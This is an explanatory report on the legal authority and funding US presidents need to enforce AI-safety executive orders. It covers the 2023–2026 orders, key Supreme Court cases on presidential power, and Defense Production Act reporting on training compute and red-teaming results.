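# Legal authority and appropriations needed to enforce executive action on AI safety in the United States

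## What can a president order about AI safety without Congress?

Since 2023, United States policy on artificial intelligence (AI) safety has rested mainly on executive orders, which are the president's written instructions to federal agencies. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both issued them, with quite different aims. Congress has considered bills on AI testing, but as of early December 2026 it had not passed one requiring private companies to submit models for testing before release. The government therefore examines the most capable systems mostly when their developers allow it. How much further a president could go alone depends on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and on whether agencies have the money and staff to carry out the president's orders.

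A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers train a model by running a long computation that adjusts its internal numbers to fit enormous amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It serves as a rough gauge of scale because a company can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it do harmful or forbidden things, such as help with a cyberattack when the request is disguised. The government's civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is in the Commerce Department.

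### What an executive order is and whom it binds

Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines an executive order or gives presidents a general power to issue one. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that the power is nonetheless beyond serious dispute. George Washington issued one of the earliest orders when he asked the heads of his departments for "a clear account" of their affairs. According to the American Bar Association's *What Is an Executive Order*, an order is written in the first person, from the president to other officials, and usually opens by invoking the authority of "the Constitution and the laws of the United States."

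Officials have to follow a president's lawful instructions, roughly as staff follow a chief executive. A private company does not work for the president, so an order needs further legal authority to bind it. Richards quotes the Supreme Court's statement that this authority "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." Orders based on the Constitution alone mostly concern the armed forces or foreign relations. Harry Truman, for example, relied on his position as commander in chief when he desegregated the military in 1948. On domestic matters, presidents usually need a power that Congress has delegated to them.

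A statute can reach further than a presidential order. Both houses of Congress must pass it, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Within constitutional limits, it can then impose duties and penalties on anyone. An agency can also write rules that bind AI developers, but only within the power Congress has delegated to it. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires the agency to publish a draft and take public comments first. A president who wants a binding rule on model testing can tell an agency to start writing one, but that instruction doesn't expand the agency's powers.

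Issuing an order is much quicker than making a rule. Under a procedure that John F. Kennedy set in 1962, the White House budget office reviews the draft, Justice Department lawyers check its legality, and the president signs it. Richards notes that presidents have skipped these steps for significant orders, and that the procedure specifies no consequence for doing so. A company also cannot challenge the president's order itself under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that that law does not reach presidents directly. In practice, the company sues the agency that carries out the order and argues that the agency has exceeded the authority Congress gave it.

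### The AI orders from 2023 to 2026, and how presidents undo them

Six steps make up the recent history. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, prints the text of most of the orders.

- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which included a duty on some developers to report to the government.
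- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.
- July 2025: Trump released the AI Action Plan. It called for removing "onerous regulations," in the words of the White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
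- 11 December 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the law firm Ropes & Gray summarizes as an instruction to federal agencies to challenge state AI regulation. It also put some federal broadband money out of reach of states with "onerous AI laws," according to the text in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents.
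- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set agencies to designing a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government models with strong cyber capabilities before wider release.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It told agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence" in their documents.

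Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. An executive order relies on presidential powers that the next president also holds, so one president can generally cancel another's order. But if Congress has written the order's content into a statute, only Congress can remove it from the law. Biden signed another order, on AI infrastructure, six days before he left office, and Trump revoked it in July 2025 in an order about data center permits.

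Undoing what agencies have already done under an order takes longer. Much of Executive Order 14179, which CustomsMobile reproduces in full from the notes to the US Code, deals with this task. Trump's advisers had to review every policy, directive and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order. Agencies then had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" whatever conflicted with the new policy, or propose doing so. If they couldn't do this immediately, they had to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda.

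How long a developer's duty lasts depends on where it is written. A duty that exists only in an executive order can end the day a president revokes the order. A formal rule normally stays in force until the agency completes another rulemaking, and a statute stays in force until Congress changes it.

### Four things an order might seek

"Executive action on AI safety" can mean directing agencies, collecting information from developers, testing models, or stopping a model's training or release. The president's own authority is enough only for directing agencies, and only within their existing powers and budgets.

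Within those bounds, a president can do a fair amount without Congress. In Executive Order 14409, Trump put the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, in charge of deciding which models are dangerous enough in cyber operations to need special handling. A president can also convene his own officials without a vote in Congress. In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Some directions to agencies also affect private people. Executive Order 14409 told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is possible because Congress had long ago made breaking into computers a crime.

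Information is harder to get, because the government needs a statute to compel a developer to provide it. Without one, any agency may ask how a developer trained a model or what its red-teaming found, but the developer may decline or answer only in part. Biden's lawyers evidently also thought a statute was necessary. The testing and reporting requirements in his 2023 order drew their authority from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, according to the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University.

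To test a model, a government laboratory needs access to it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, the laboratory can download them. If the model is unreleased, the laboratory needs either the developer's agreement or a law that compels access. So far the government has relied on agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the results. The report says Executive Order 14409 could similarly leave gaps if major developers do not participate.

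Stopping a company from training or releasing a model is the most intrusive of the four, and Executive Order 14409 is worded most cautiously on this point. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can hold back a model voluntarily, including at officials' request, but the government needs authority from some other law to compel it. The question matters now because, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. CRS lists that episode among the administration's "other approaches," separate from the June order.

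### The renaming order of September 2026

Trump's most recent order in the series tells the government to call AI "Super Intelligence," or SI. Its low stakes make the legal limits easy to see. According to the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials, to the "maximum extent permitted by law." Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. NIST soon posted a notice that it was updating its communications.

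Trump could not amend the law. Congress defined artificial intelligence in section 9401 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, as part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Broadly, the definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The order adopts that definition for SI, so federal law covers the same systems as before. Similarly, the Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary designation since September 2025, under another executive order.

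The new name also fits the statutory definition poorly. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted a week before the signing that "super intelligence" was already a term of art. AI researchers generally use it for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, while the statutory definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. Wiley Rein's lawyers raise the more practical concern that federal terms may diverge from those in industry standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs.

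The 2020 definition remains law until Congress votes to change it, and Trump's order starts the process of asking Congress to do so. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of SI for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the existing one. That deadline fell on 28 November 2026. No draft appears to have been made public by 5 December, though Kratsios may have delivered one privately.

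Stanciuc also notes that the only consultation the order cites is a poll on Trump's social media account, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence." A president does not have to publish a proposal or consider comments before telling his own staff what to call something, although an agency ordinarily must do both before adding a new definition to its regulations.

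On the day Trump signed the order, technology executives signed a separate accord with the White House (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). As is typical of the administration's approach, the order directs agencies, and companies take on commitments only by agreement.

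### The clause at the end of the order

Executive orders on AI often end with the same few lines of boilerplate, which form section 5 of Executive Order 14409 and appear in nearly identical words in Executive Order 14179. One line provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a citizen who thinks an agency has neglected its testing duties cannot sue under the order. Another preserves the authority the law already gives each agency. The most important line here requires agencies to implement the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations."

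The phrase "applicable law" in an executive order limits agencies to the powers they already have. If a president orders an agency to obtain developers' red-teaming results and no statute lets the agency demand them, the agency can only ask for them, as it could have done without the order. Lawyers for a company that receives such a request will first check whether a statute backs it.

The other condition is an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a stated amount for a stated purpose within a stated time. Only Congress can pass one. A president can tell an agency to prioritize a task, but the agency has to pay for it from existing appropriations that cover the task. For example, the only expense that the June 2026 order assigns is the cost of publishing it in the Federal Register, which falls to the Department of War. The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for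 software vulnerabilities that AI helps to find, but the Congressional Research Service observed that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for one in its budget for fiscal year 2027.

An order to test frontier models must rely on a statute that requires the developer to cooperate and an appropriation that pays for people who know how to do the testing.

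## When does an order need a statute behind it?

Courts set the tests for when a president needs a statute, and how clear it must be, in cases about steel mills, Iranian assets, power plants and tariffs. No court has ruled on an order requiring licenses for AI training, but judges would apply the same tests to one.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The United States was fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later to say that Congress could reject it, but Congress took no action.

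The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer. The Court ruled for them by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, found no statute that authorized the seizure. Two laws, including the Defense Production Act, let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it hadn't met those conditions. It called the Defense Production Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

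Turning to the Constitution, Black rejected the argument that a commander in chief may seize private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. He called such a seizure "a job for the Nation's lawmakers." He also thought Truman's order looked too much like a statute because it gave reasons for a policy, proclaimed the policy as a rule of conduct, and authorized an official to write further rules.

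The government had strong evidence of danger. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett swore that a stoppage would immediately cut production of essential weapons, and the companies offered nothing to contradict him. The three dissenters relied heavily on this evidence. The majority ruled against Truman anyway, because the danger did not give him a power that Congress had withheld. Proving that a particular training run was dangerous would not give a president such a power either.

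Lawyers now cite Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion at least as often as Black's. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president then has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and a challenger faces a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither authorized the action nor ruled it out. The president has only his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may both have authority. Jackson expected events to decide such cases more than legal theory.
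3. The action conflicts with what Congress has said or implied. Presidential power is then at its "lowest ebb," and a court can uphold the action only if Congress has no power to legislate on the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had already provided other ways to deal with such a crisis, and Truman had used none of them. Black also noted that in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed the government to seize plants in labor emergencies.

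### A case the president won

The government did better in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which grew out of the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The background here comes from *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington 2013), an abridged edition of the case for students. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency and froze the Iranian government's assets in the United States under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on transactions with a foreign link. Dames & Moore, an American company, sued Iran for money it was owed for studies of a planned nuclear plant. A court put a hold on Iranian funds so that the company could collect.

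The United States then reached an agreement with Iran that freed the hostages and sent claims like this one to an international tribunal. To carry it out, Carter and his successor, Ronald Reagan, canceled the holds on Iranian assets, ordered the assets transferred, and suspended the claims in American courts. Dames & Moore sued the Treasury Secretary, Donald Regan.

The Court found that IEEPA authorized the president to cancel the holds and transfer the assets, which put those steps in Jackson's first category. IEEPA did not authorize him to suspend lawsuits, because a claim for damages is not itself a transaction in Iranian property. The Court still upheld the suspension, because presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments by executive agreement and Congress had implicitly approved the practice. Congress had also not objected to the Iranian settlement. Justice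 William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, emphasized how narrow the ruling was.

An AI licensing order would not fit this precedent well, because presidents have no long practice of licensing computations for Congress to have accepted. The closest example is the short-lived reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order, which did not require anyone to get permission.

### How judges read the statute

If the president does cite a statute, the main dispute is over what it means. For forty years, agencies had an advantage in such disputes. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case about air pollution, a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judge would have read it differently.

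In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over a fisheries rule, the U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law." The majority held that judges must therefore use their own judgment about whether an agency has acted within its authority.

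A judge may still find an agency's reading of a statute persuasive, especially where it depends on facts within the agency's expertise. Congress can also deliberately give an agency discretion. The court then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. If a law told the Commerce Department to license training runs that pose "an unreasonable risk to national security," the department would have considerable room to decide which runs qualify. But if the law covered only reports, the department's technical expertise would not allow it to require licenses.

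Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims an extraordinary power must show "clear congressional authorization" for it, not just a plausible reading of a statute. The best-known statement of the doctrine is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction." In 2015 the agency interpreted "system" to include moving electricity production from coal to gas and renewables. The agency projected that coal's share of generation would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030.

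Six justices held that Congress had not given the agency this power. They noted that the agency had found a major new power in a vague, rarely used provision, and that Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected a similar program. They also cited the billions of dollars at stake and the agency's lack of traditional expertise in running the electricity grid. The Court used similar reasoning to block a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

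No fixed number of these features makes a question "major." An order on frontier models would probably have several, since leading developers spend enormous sums on training and Congress has been debating AI bills without passing a testing requirement.

### The tariff ruling of February 2026

The most recent major test of presidential power under an old statute is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026. Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs, including a duty of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. The government relied on the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that its case depended on those two words, which are separated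 by sixteen others in the statute. The Court held, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Many statutes let officials "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that word includes taxing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, regulates securities trading but cannot tax it. When Congress does let a president set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and typically limits the rate or duration or sets a procedure the president must follow. And no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the nearly fifty years since Congress passed it.

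Justice Elena Kagan based her argument on the text of IEEPA, which lists nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction. Together they give 99 possible powers, and apart from the one in dispute, none involves raising revenue.

All six justices in the majority agreed on the reading of the statute, but only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine.

| Justices | View of the major questions doctrine | Tariffs under IEEPA |
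|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Applied it and found no clear authorization | Unlawful |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Unnecessary, because ordinary reading gives the same answer | Unlawful |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Does not apply to foreign affairs statutes, and the tariffs would satisfy it anyway | Lawful |

The three justices who applied the doctrine do not fully agree on what it is. Justice Neil Gorsuch treats it as a rule that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates a major power. Justice Amy Coney Barrett regards it as a way of reading words in context and would accept "less obvious" clues that Congress meant to delegate. An AI order that relied on suggestive but general statutory wording might therefore have a better chance with Barrett than with Gorsuch.

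The ruling does not settle whether a president could require licenses for AI training. A license is not a tax, and IEEPA lists "licenses" among the means a president may use. Roberts also declined to define the full extent of the power to regulate imports. But the majority's reasoning would weaken any president's claim to a licensing power based on a new reading of a decades-old law. Government lawyers would have to explain why no earlier president had claimed that power and why Congress had not stated it explicitly, as it did when it required licenses for nuclear reactors in the Atomic Energy Act.

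### Are national security powers different?

Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that judges should read foreign affairs and national security statutes without requiring especially clear wording. He reasoned that Congress usually writes such laws broadly because it cannot foresee what a president will need to do, so a judge who insists on specific wording is likely to misunderstand what Congress intended. He added that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute, and that Congress could still restrain a president by withholding money.

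One of his main examples was *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The law did not mention detention, but the Court found that it allowed the military to detain an American who had taken up arms with the Taliban.

Roberts answered that the doctrine has no exception for emergencies, and that one for foreign affairs made little sense in a tariff case because the president has no peacetime tariff power of his own. He left open whether an exception might cover "other powers that implicate foreign affairs." Gorsuch conceded that the doctrine may apply with less force where the president has independent constitutional authority, as he does over troops in wartime, and he explained *Hamdi* on that basis. But he would not exempt every statute that a president uses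 for a foreign policy purpose. He asked whether climate change or the Covid pandemic would count as foreign affairs under Kavanaugh's approach. AI raises the same problem, because a president could justify almost any AI rule by pointing to competition with China.

The tariff ruling counts against the broadest form of Kavanaugh's view. The government told the Court that the tariffs had helped secure trade deals and were part of negotiations over the war in Ukraine, and it still lost. But only three justices rejected a foreign affairs exception, in a case about taxes. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson did not need to decide the point. Courts might still read a broadly worded security statute broadly, especially when the president also has constitutional powers in the area.

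In the steel case, Jackson would have given a president the "widest latitude" in commanding the armed forces against the outside world, but no such indulgence when the president turned that power on a lawful economic dispute at home. An order to keep a foreign military from obtaining a model is closer to the first situation, while an order requiring an American company to get permission before doing research in its own data center seems closer to the second.

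### How a challenge proceeds

A challenger first needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. A developer planning a training run above the licensing threshold would have little trouble showing one, because it would have to apply for a license, wait or cancel the run. A cloud company that expected to sell the computing time could probably point to lost business. Someone who only wanted to see the model released would struggle to show an injury.

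States can also sue if an order affects them directly. Five small businesses and twelve states brought one of the two tariff cases. In *West Virginia*, states had standing because the 2015 rule required them to regulate their power plants more strictly.

Voluntary schemes are harder to challenge because a developer that declines to participate will find it hard to show an injury unless an agency attaches some consequence to declining. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's commentary on Executive Order 14409, notes that the order does not say what happens to developers that don't participate. That omission could leave agencies room to create incentives.

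The suit would normally name the official who enforces the order, as the steel companies named Sawyer and Dames & Moore named Regan. This avoids the difficulty of suing the president, and an injunction against the Commerce Secretary is enough to stop a Commerce licensing program. Because the suit targets enforcement, if an order only tells the department to design a licensing system, there may be nothing to challenge until the department issues a rule or threatens to penalize someone.

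The Administrative Procedure Act then gives the developer several grounds for attack:

- The agency exceeded the power that Congress gave it, or violated the Constitution.
- It skipped a required step, usually public comment. The government might claim an exception, since the act excuses agencies that have good cause to act faster and exempts rules on military or foreign affairs functions.
- It acted arbitrarily, for example by failing to explain why it chose one computing threshold over another.

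The government's options after a loss depend on why it lost. If the developer wins because the agency skipped the comment period, the agency can take comments and issue the rule again. If the court finds that no statute authorizes licensing, only Congress can authorize it.

Challengers also have to choose the right court. The two small businesses in *Learning Resources* won in a federal district court in Washington, but the U.S. Supreme Court ordered their case dismissed because tariff disputes belong in the Court of International Trade. The binding ruling came in a parallel case that had started in that court. A suit over AI licensing would probably begin in an ordinary district court, unless the statute behind the license named a different one.

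Litigation can be fast. The Court decided the steel case 55 days after Truman's order, although an appeals court let the government keep the mills in the meantime. But the final ruling in the tariff litigation came about a year after the first tariffs.

### A worked example: a license to train

Suppose a president orders that nobody in the United States may begin a training run above 10^26 operations without a license from the Commerce Department. Biden's 2023 order used that number as a threshold for reporting. The disclaimer of licensing in Executive Order 14409 would not prevent a president from issuing this new order.

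A developer can work out before a training run whether it needs a license, which helps it to show standing. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would together perform 4 × 10^19 per second and reach the threshold in about 29 days. The run could finish in about half the time that the steel case took, so both sides would care a great deal about what the court allowed while the case was pending.

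In court, government lawyers would first need to name the particular statute the president is relying on. No act of Congress mentions a license to train an AI model. The likely candidates are the Defense Production Act, which covers defense contracts, supplies and information from industry, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which applies only when there is a foreign link.

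If the government named no statute, the order would fall into Jackson's second category at best. The developer would argue that it belongs in the third, and might point out that when Congress legislated on AI risk in 2020, it told NIST to develop a voluntary framework. This is weaker evidence than the steel companies had, since a law that encourages voluntary standards does not necessarily rule out mandatory ones. But in either category, the president would need his own constitutional power over private research inside the country, and *Youngstown* makes that very hard to argue.

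If the government named a statute, it would claim the first category. That claim succeeds only if the statute covers licensing, so the judge would have to examine the text.

The government's best argument under the Defense Production Act probably rests on the president's power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. Its lawyers could argue that data centers are facilities, and that deciding who may use them for very large training runs allocates them. A developer challenging the order would reply that allocating means distributing scarce supplies, and that Congress would not have used the word to let a president decide whether anyone may do a kind of research. The developer's reading is more natural, and after *Loper Bright* the judge would not have to accept the Commerce Department's interpretation.

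IEEPA has the advantage of mentioning licenses, but if an American company trains a model in its own data center with American money, the government may not be able to identify a foreign interest in the transaction.

The major questions doctrine would weaken the government's position under the Defense Production Act. The claimed power would be new, the statute dates from 1950, and the order would control the most important projects in a huge industry. The government could answer that only a handful of companies train models on this scale, and that defense is the president's responsibility. All six justices in the *West Virginia* majority would have reason to demand clear authorization, though Kavanaugh might regard the act as a national security statute and read it more broadly.

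The justices could vote differently under IEEPA if there were a real foreign link, such as a foreign government's stake in the developer. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would not apply the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson have objected to the doctrine before, and in the student debt case all three read broad emergency wording in the government's favor. A license with solid support in the statute's text could therefore win a majority of the same nine justices without passing the major questions test.

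If the order covered an ordinary domestic training run, a district judge would probably block it, perhaps within weeks. Lawyers disagree about how much a convincing emergency would change this. Some expect judges to hesitate before stopping a president who shows them classified evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe, and Jackson thought that cases in the zone of twilight would often depend on events. Others would point to *Youngstown*, where the government lost despite having sworn evidence of danger during a war. Developers might also argue that training a model is protected speech, an objection they could raise even against a licensing law that Congress had passed. An order that covered only foreign-owned developers, or that required reports instead of permission, would be more likely to survive in court.

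## Can the Defense Production Act make developers report on training and red-teaming?

The government has already used the Defense Production Act (DPA) once to make developers report. In early 2024, Biden's Commerce Department demanded information from companies building the largest models. No company is known to have challenged the demand in court, so no judge has decided whether this Korean War law lets the government require regular reporting on AI. The power is also temporary, and as of 8 December 2026, most of the act was due to expire on 11 December.

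### The three titles still in force

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 with seven titles. Four of them let the president requisition property, set wages and prices, settle labor disputes and control credit. Congress let those four lapse after the Korean War, according to Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony that an analyst at the Congressional Research Service gave to a House subcommittee. Three titles remain:

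- Title I lets the president require a company to accept certain contracts and perform them ahead of its other work. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities.
- Title III lets him pay companies to expand production, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies.
- Title VII contains the definitions, the expiry date and several separate powers, including the power to collect information.

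Title III has received the most money. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion more for fiscal year 2027. A president could conceivably use Title III to subsidize secure computers for testing AI models, but a developer could turn the subsidy down.

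The president may use these powers only for "national defense," which Congress defines broadly to include military and energy production, stockpiling, space and homeland security. Congress added disaster preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003. Presidents of both parties have relied on this broad definition. After the 2017 hurricanes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency placed 515 priority orders and contracts under Title I in about three months, and Biden invoked the same title during the 2022 infant formula shortage.

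### Section 705: the power to ask questions

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4555) lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person, including a corporation, whether or not it is a defense contractor. Officials can also require a company to submit reports and keep records, inspect its premises and property, and take sworn testimony.

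The purpose is more limited, because the president may collect only what is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the DPA. Congress later specified that this includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Presidents have delegated the power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the studies.

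The section also imposes two conditions. An official must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Under the second condition, a developer that had voluntarily given its test results to CAISI could argue that Commerce had no right to demand them again.

A company that hands over information can ask for confidential treatment. Officials then may not publish or disclose the information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule commits a crime. Companies are more likely to answer fully when their trade secrets are protected, but the rule would also usually keep outside researchers from seeing the red-teaming results.

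Willfully refusing to answer is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can instead ask a federal district court to order it to comply. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt, and the judge can impose fines that grow every day until it complies.

### What Biden's 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models," or intended to. Roughly, these are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies had to keep the government informed about:

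- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done about any problems.

Until NIST issued the red-teaming guidance it was supposed to write, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon had no result to report.

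Biden's order set three initial thresholds, which Commerce could change later:

| What it covered | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second |

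The owner of a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if nobody was training a frontier model on it. At full theoretical speed, a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs use only part of that speed, and at 40% the same work would take about 29 days, as in the earlier example with 100,000 chips. The two thresholds are therefore reasonably consistent, since a cluster just large enough to report could complete a reportable training run in about a month.

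The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because models of DNA and proteins need much less computation than general-purpose models. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, released in June 2024, used about 10^24 operations, which is ten times the biological threshold but only 1% of the general one.

### Working out whether a model is over the line

The usual estimate of training compute is:

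Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more per parameter to work out how each should change, for a total of six, which is the 6 in the formula.

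For a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 operations

This is 1% below the threshold, and the developer would reach it by training the same model on about 333 billion more tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so a company could train one of the best openly available models of that year and stay well below the general threshold.

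The formula is only an approximation, and an error of a few percent matters to a company this close to the threshold. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token. If the 500-billion-parameter model used 50 billion at a time, the estimate would fall to about 9.9 × 10^24 operations. Developers often continue training a model by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers, and they may use one model to write training text for another. A reporting rule has to specify whether this computation counts as training, or companies will reasonably calculate their totals in different ways.

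A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful as developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. The government can lower it, but would then receive more reports about harmless models. Compute is most useful for deciding which developers to ask, and red-teaming results give much better evidence of what a model can do.

### The survey and the proposed rule

The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had used the DPA to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. BIS also ran a pilot survey that year. In September, the bureau proposed a permanent rule that would have added AI to its industrial survey regulations.

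Under the proposal, a company would have had to notify BIS each quarter if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. Owners of large clusters would have had the same duty. BIS would then have sent them questions about training, security and red-teaming to answer within 30 days. The proposal raised the networking speed in the cluster test from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and had no separate threshold for biological models. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

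Commerce took comments until October 2024 but had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. When Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, each part of the scheme ended differently:

- The duty in the order, including all three thresholds, ended with the revocation.
- Commerce no longer had instructions to collect the reports, and it is not known to have repeated the AI survey. The confidentiality rule still protects what companies had already submitted, because it comes from the statute.
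- The proposed rule never became final, so it never bound anyone.

Trump's revocation did not affect section 705 or cancel the general delegation to the Commerce Secretary, which predates Biden's order. As long as the DPA remains in force, a president could restart the reports by telling Commerce to send another survey.

### What a refusal would cost

The maximum fine of $10,000 is tiny compared with the cost of the training run it is meant to make developers report. Reaching 10^26 operations on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing alone costs about $139 million. The fine is about 0.007% of that, which would pay for three minutes of computing on the whole cluster.

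The limit for a company is probably higher, because a general sentencing law, section 3571 of title 18, allows fines of up to $200,000 for an organization convicted of this class of crime, even where an older statute names a smaller sum. A fine of that size would cover the cost of running the cluster for an hour.

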